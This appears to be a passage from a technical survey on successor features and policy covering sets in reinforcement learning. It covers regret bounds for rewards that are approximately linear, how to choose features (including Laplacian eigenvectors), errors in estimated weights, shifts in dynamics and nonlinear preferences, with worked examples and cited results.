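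A neural version was tested on eight discrete-action tasks, using two million training steps and eight random seeds. Among six methods, it had the best average rank for hypervolume, 1.75, compared with 3.00 for the next method and 4.25 for linear weighting. Its lead in expected utility was small, 3.12 against 3.38 for the next method, and the uncertainty intervals overlapped. On eight continuous-control tasks, a simplified version with a learned model had an average rank of 1.25 on both measures, while GPI-PD ranked last of three. Ranks do not show how far apart the methods were, and neither hypervolume nor expected utility measures the largest regret.

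Testing at sampled weights gives a limited guarantee. If 64 independently drawn weight vectors all have regret below ε, we can be 95% confident that regret exceeds ε on at most about 4.6% of the weight set, though it could be large there. For a fixed list of policies, regret changes between two weight vectors by at most the distance between them times the largest distance between achievable totals. If the tested weights are close enough together and all have regret below ε, regret can't be far above ε anywhere in the weight set. This bound doesn't apply to a network, which may produce a different policy for every weight vector.

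A designer can combine the two approaches by choosing a finite list of inputs for the network, freezing the resulting policies and measuring their feature totals. These policies then form an ordinary policy set, and a regret bound that holds at the set's corner weights also holds for every reward in between.

### Rewards that are not exactly linear

Suppose the true reward r differs from a linear reward φ · w by at most δ at every step. The value of any policy then differs by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ) between the two rewards. Let π be the policy the agent chooses, and let π\* be the best policy for r. Writing v for value,

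v(π\*, r) − v(π, r) ≤ v(π\*, φ·w) − v(π, φ·w) + 2δ/(1 − γ).

The difference on the right is at most π's regret under the linear reward. A reward outside the linear family therefore adds at most 2δ/(1 − γ) to that regret. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this bound is 2, while a policy earning 1 per step has a value of 100.

Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, prove a bound with the same term and two others. One is 2/(1 − γ) times the distance from the linear reward to the nearest reward the agent trained on, and the other is 2/(1 − γ) times the prediction error. If the policy set is an ε-coverage and predictions are exact, we can replace the sum of these two terms with ε.

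The bound is tight when the agent cannot distinguish two actions. Suppose one earns δ and the other −δ at every step, but both have a feature value of zero. The linear reward is then zero for both, so the agent may choose the worse one forever and lose exactly 2δ/(1 − γ). An error that is the same for every action and state causes no loss because it changes every policy's value equally, so only the difference between the highest and lowest error matters.

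Agents usually fit the weights by least squares, which minimises the average squared error, but the bound depends on the largest error. Suppose only one cell in a grid of 400 has a reward of 1. Predicting zero everywhere gives a mean squared error of 0.0025. But if the agent could stay in that cell, ignoring it would reduce the discounted return by up to 100 at γ = 0.99.

### Which features lose the least?

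Barreto et al. (2018) use the rewards of training tasks as the features. If those rewards span the family, the features can still represent every reward in it, and the successor features become ordinary action values for the training tasks.

Learned features can also work well. In their earlier work, Barreto and colleagues tested an agent on 250 tasks in a four-room environment where the objects' values changed from task to task. One version received features that expressed the rewards exactly, and others learned approximate features from the first 20 tasks. All versions more than doubled the average return of a method that reused old policies without successor features. The versions with learned features seemed to reach good performance sooner than the one with exact features, perhaps because their features were active in most states and gave a more frequent learning signal.

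If there are fewer features than states, no set of features works for every reward, because some non-zero reward is uncorrelated with all of them. Least squares then gives that reward zero weights, and the agent learns nothing about the task. A designer can still look for the features that do best on average.

*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) finds the best features for three kinds of random reward, without assuming that rewards are linear in the features: independent random values at every state, a single random goal, and rewards scattered over random states. The same features are best for all three.

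The calculation uses each action's advantage over the reference policy. The best features are the rewards with the largest average squared advantage for their size. A constant reward gives every action zero advantage, so including it as a feature does not help the agent choose. In deterministic environments with γ close to 1, the best features vary slowly across the environment. When γ is close to 0, they vary sharply, because the agent only has to compare immediate rewards.

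Ollivier also finds that a common training loss cannot be used to identify good features. For random dense rewards and random goals, the expected squared violation of the value recursion depends only on the number of independent features, so two sets with the same number have the same loss even if one leads to much better behaviour.

These results hold for a strong penalty on moving away from a reference policy, up to terms of order 1/T², where T is the strength of the penalty. Covering policies lie at vertices of the feature polytope, which may be far from any exploratory reference policy. The results therefore help in choosing features for cautious changes to existing behaviour, but they don't give the features that minimise a covering set's largest regret. Ollivier provides no algorithm for learning the features.

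### Smooth rewards and the Laplacian

A related choice is to use eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes which states are close together under some exploring policy. The first eigenvectors vary smoothly across states, and later ones oscillate more. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (Chandrasekar and Machado, 2026) bounds the error from keeping only the first k eigenvectors.

For symmetric transition probabilities P, let ‖r‖_G² be half the sum of P(i, j) · (r(i) − r(j))² over all pairs of states, which measures how much the reward changes between neighbours. If cᵢ is the reward's coefficient on the i-th eigenvector and λᵢ is the eigenvalue, then ‖r‖_G² is the sum of λᵢcᵢ². The squared coefficients after the first k therefore sum to at most ‖r‖_G²/λₖ₊₁, so keeping only the first k eigenvectors changes no state's reward by more than ‖r‖_G/√λₖ₊₁. Dividing by 1 − γ gives the paper's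 bound on the difference between the optimal values of the true and approximate rewards. The regret from acting on the approximate reward can be twice as large, by the argument above.

The bound is useful for smooth rewards but loose for single-goal rewards. On a grid that wraps around at the edges, with random moves to the four neighbours, a reward of 1 in one cell has ‖r‖_G = 1. The eigenvalues never exceed 2, so for any incomplete set of eigenvectors the bound is at least 0.71/(1 − γ), while the optimal value is at most 1/(1 − γ).

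Chandrasekar and Machado tested the features on three simulated bodies with four tasks each. A network learned policies from data without rewards, and the agent then estimated the weights from 10,000 labelled samples. The next table shows average scores with 50 features on one of three datasets. Its last two columns show how the scores changed after further training of an option keyboard, which selects new weights every five steps.

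| Body | Forward-backward features | Laplacian features | Change with keyboard, 10 features | Change with keyboard, 50 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 622 | 591 | +15% | 0% |
| Quadruped | 612 | 597 | +3% | +26% |
| Walker | 484 | 588 | +447% | +72% |

The two kinds of features did not differ significantly overall. Adding features stopped helping somewhere between 20 and 50, and the quadruped did best with only one, which captured its torso height. Agents trained separately for each task still scored much higher, so performance with the features was below what was possible.

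The keyboard's gains show that switching between behaviours can go beyond the linear span of the features. However, each controller needed 200,000 further interactions with the true reward, so the gains reflect learning after the reward is known rather than coverage prepared in advance. The keyboard also reduced performance on some tasks, including a 20% drop on one of the cheetah's backward tasks with 50 features. The controller could have matched the original policy there by choosing the same weights at every step. Chandrasekar and Machado attribute the drop to exploration that failed to find those weights.

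### When the weights must be estimated

If an agent chooses a policy using estimated weights ŵ instead of the true w, its additional loss is at most the distance between w and ŵ times the largest distance between the feature totals of two policies in its set. For the robot with {A, B, C} and simplex weights, an error of 0.1 in the red weight adds at most 0.9 to the loss. The added loss reaches 0.9 when the true red weight is 0.233 and the estimate is just above 1/3, so the robot chooses B although C is better.

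For generalised policy improvement, Barreto and colleagues count an error in the weights as part of the prediction error, which leads to a factor of 1/(1 − γ)² in the bound. Treating the weight error as a reward error gives a better bound. The agent acts consistently for a slightly wrong linear reward, so the loss is at most 2δ/(1 − γ), where δ is the largest one-step reward error.

More data doesn't always identify the weights. Suppose the robot's owner gives one score for each trip, and the robot has taken only route D, which has two items of each colour. A score of 2 shows that the weights sum to one but not which colour matters, and repeating route D can't resolve this. If the robot has to choose now, B limits the regret to 3, whereas A or C could lead to a regret of 8. If it can make another trial trip first, taking route A reveals the red weight and therefore the blue one too.

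### When the start or the dynamics change

A policy set covers the reward family for a particular start distribution. Suppose the robot always starts in room X, where each of its policies collects either four red or four blue items. None of them enters room Y, so they may all collect red items there. If the robot is then started in Y and only blue items count, the set-max policy earns 0, although collecting the blue items would earn 4. Generalised policy improvement would choose the blue items if its predictions were accurate in Y, but training may have included no data from that room.

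Including more starting states in training fixes this, although the guarantee is weaker for rare ones. Let p₀(s) be the probability of starting in s. For any given reward, one policy is optimal from every state, so if the average regret is at most ε, the regret from s is at most ε/p₀(s). With 100 equally likely starting states, an average regret of 0.1 allows a regret of 10 from one of them. If coverage is exact, ε is 0, and so is the regret from every starting state included in training.

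Changes in the dynamics can be more harmful. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the robot has two policies, one earning 1 per step and the other 0.99, so their values are 100 and 99. If the first policy now has a 0.5% chance at each step of permanently breaking the robot, its value falls to about 67. An agent that still relies on the old values chooses this policy and has a regret of 32.

In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) extend the usual bound to changes in transition dynamics. They assume that transition probabilities are also weighted sums of known features, with weights p for the new environment and q for the old one. Their bound includes a mismatch term that is at most min(2, L · ‖p − q‖), where the constant L depends on those features, and that vanishes when the dynamics match. On grid tasks with unseen combinations of reward and dynamics, their network reached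 a policy accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 86.7% for universal successor features.

### When preferences are not linear in the totals

Suppose the robot's owner cares about the smaller of the two average totals over many trips. Route B alone scores 5, while the earlier mixture, which takes B with probability 8/9 and C otherwise, scores 5.33. The covering set already contains both routes, but the robot must mix them instead of choosing the best single route.

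The guarantee extends to any preference over average totals. A set that covers every direction attains all the vertices of the feature polytope, so a random choice among its policies can produce any achievable average totals. If coverage is only approximate, with regret at most ε for all weights of length at most one, every achievable vector is within ε of the set's convex hull, as shown earlier. An owner whose satisfaction changes by at most L per unit of distance then loses at most Lε, if the robot may randomise and chooses the best mixture.

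The conclusion changes if the owner judges each trip separately, as in the earlier example of items needed in pairs. The same mixture then scores only 4.44 on average, because a trip along C is worth nothing. Kubo and colleagues' guarantees, too, cover only preferences over average totals.

A covering set can still be useful for some preferences that depend on what happened earlier. *Planning with a Learned Policy Basis to Optimally Solve Complex Tasks* (Kuric, Infante and colleagues, 2024) considers instructions such as "get coffee and mail in any order, then go to an office". It gives each possible destination its own feature and builds a covering set for rewards on those destinations. A planner then tracks which parts of the instruction remain. For each destination, the planner calculates the value of continuing from there and uses these values as the weights for the current stage.

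Since the set contains an optimal policy for any such weights, the planner can solve a new instruction optimally without training more policies, even when transitions are random. The start distribution must include every destination, because the agent starts the next stage from the destination it has just reached. The method also requires instructions that can be broken down into reaching destinations. An owner who wants red and blue items in pairs would first have to add the robot's current item counts to its state.
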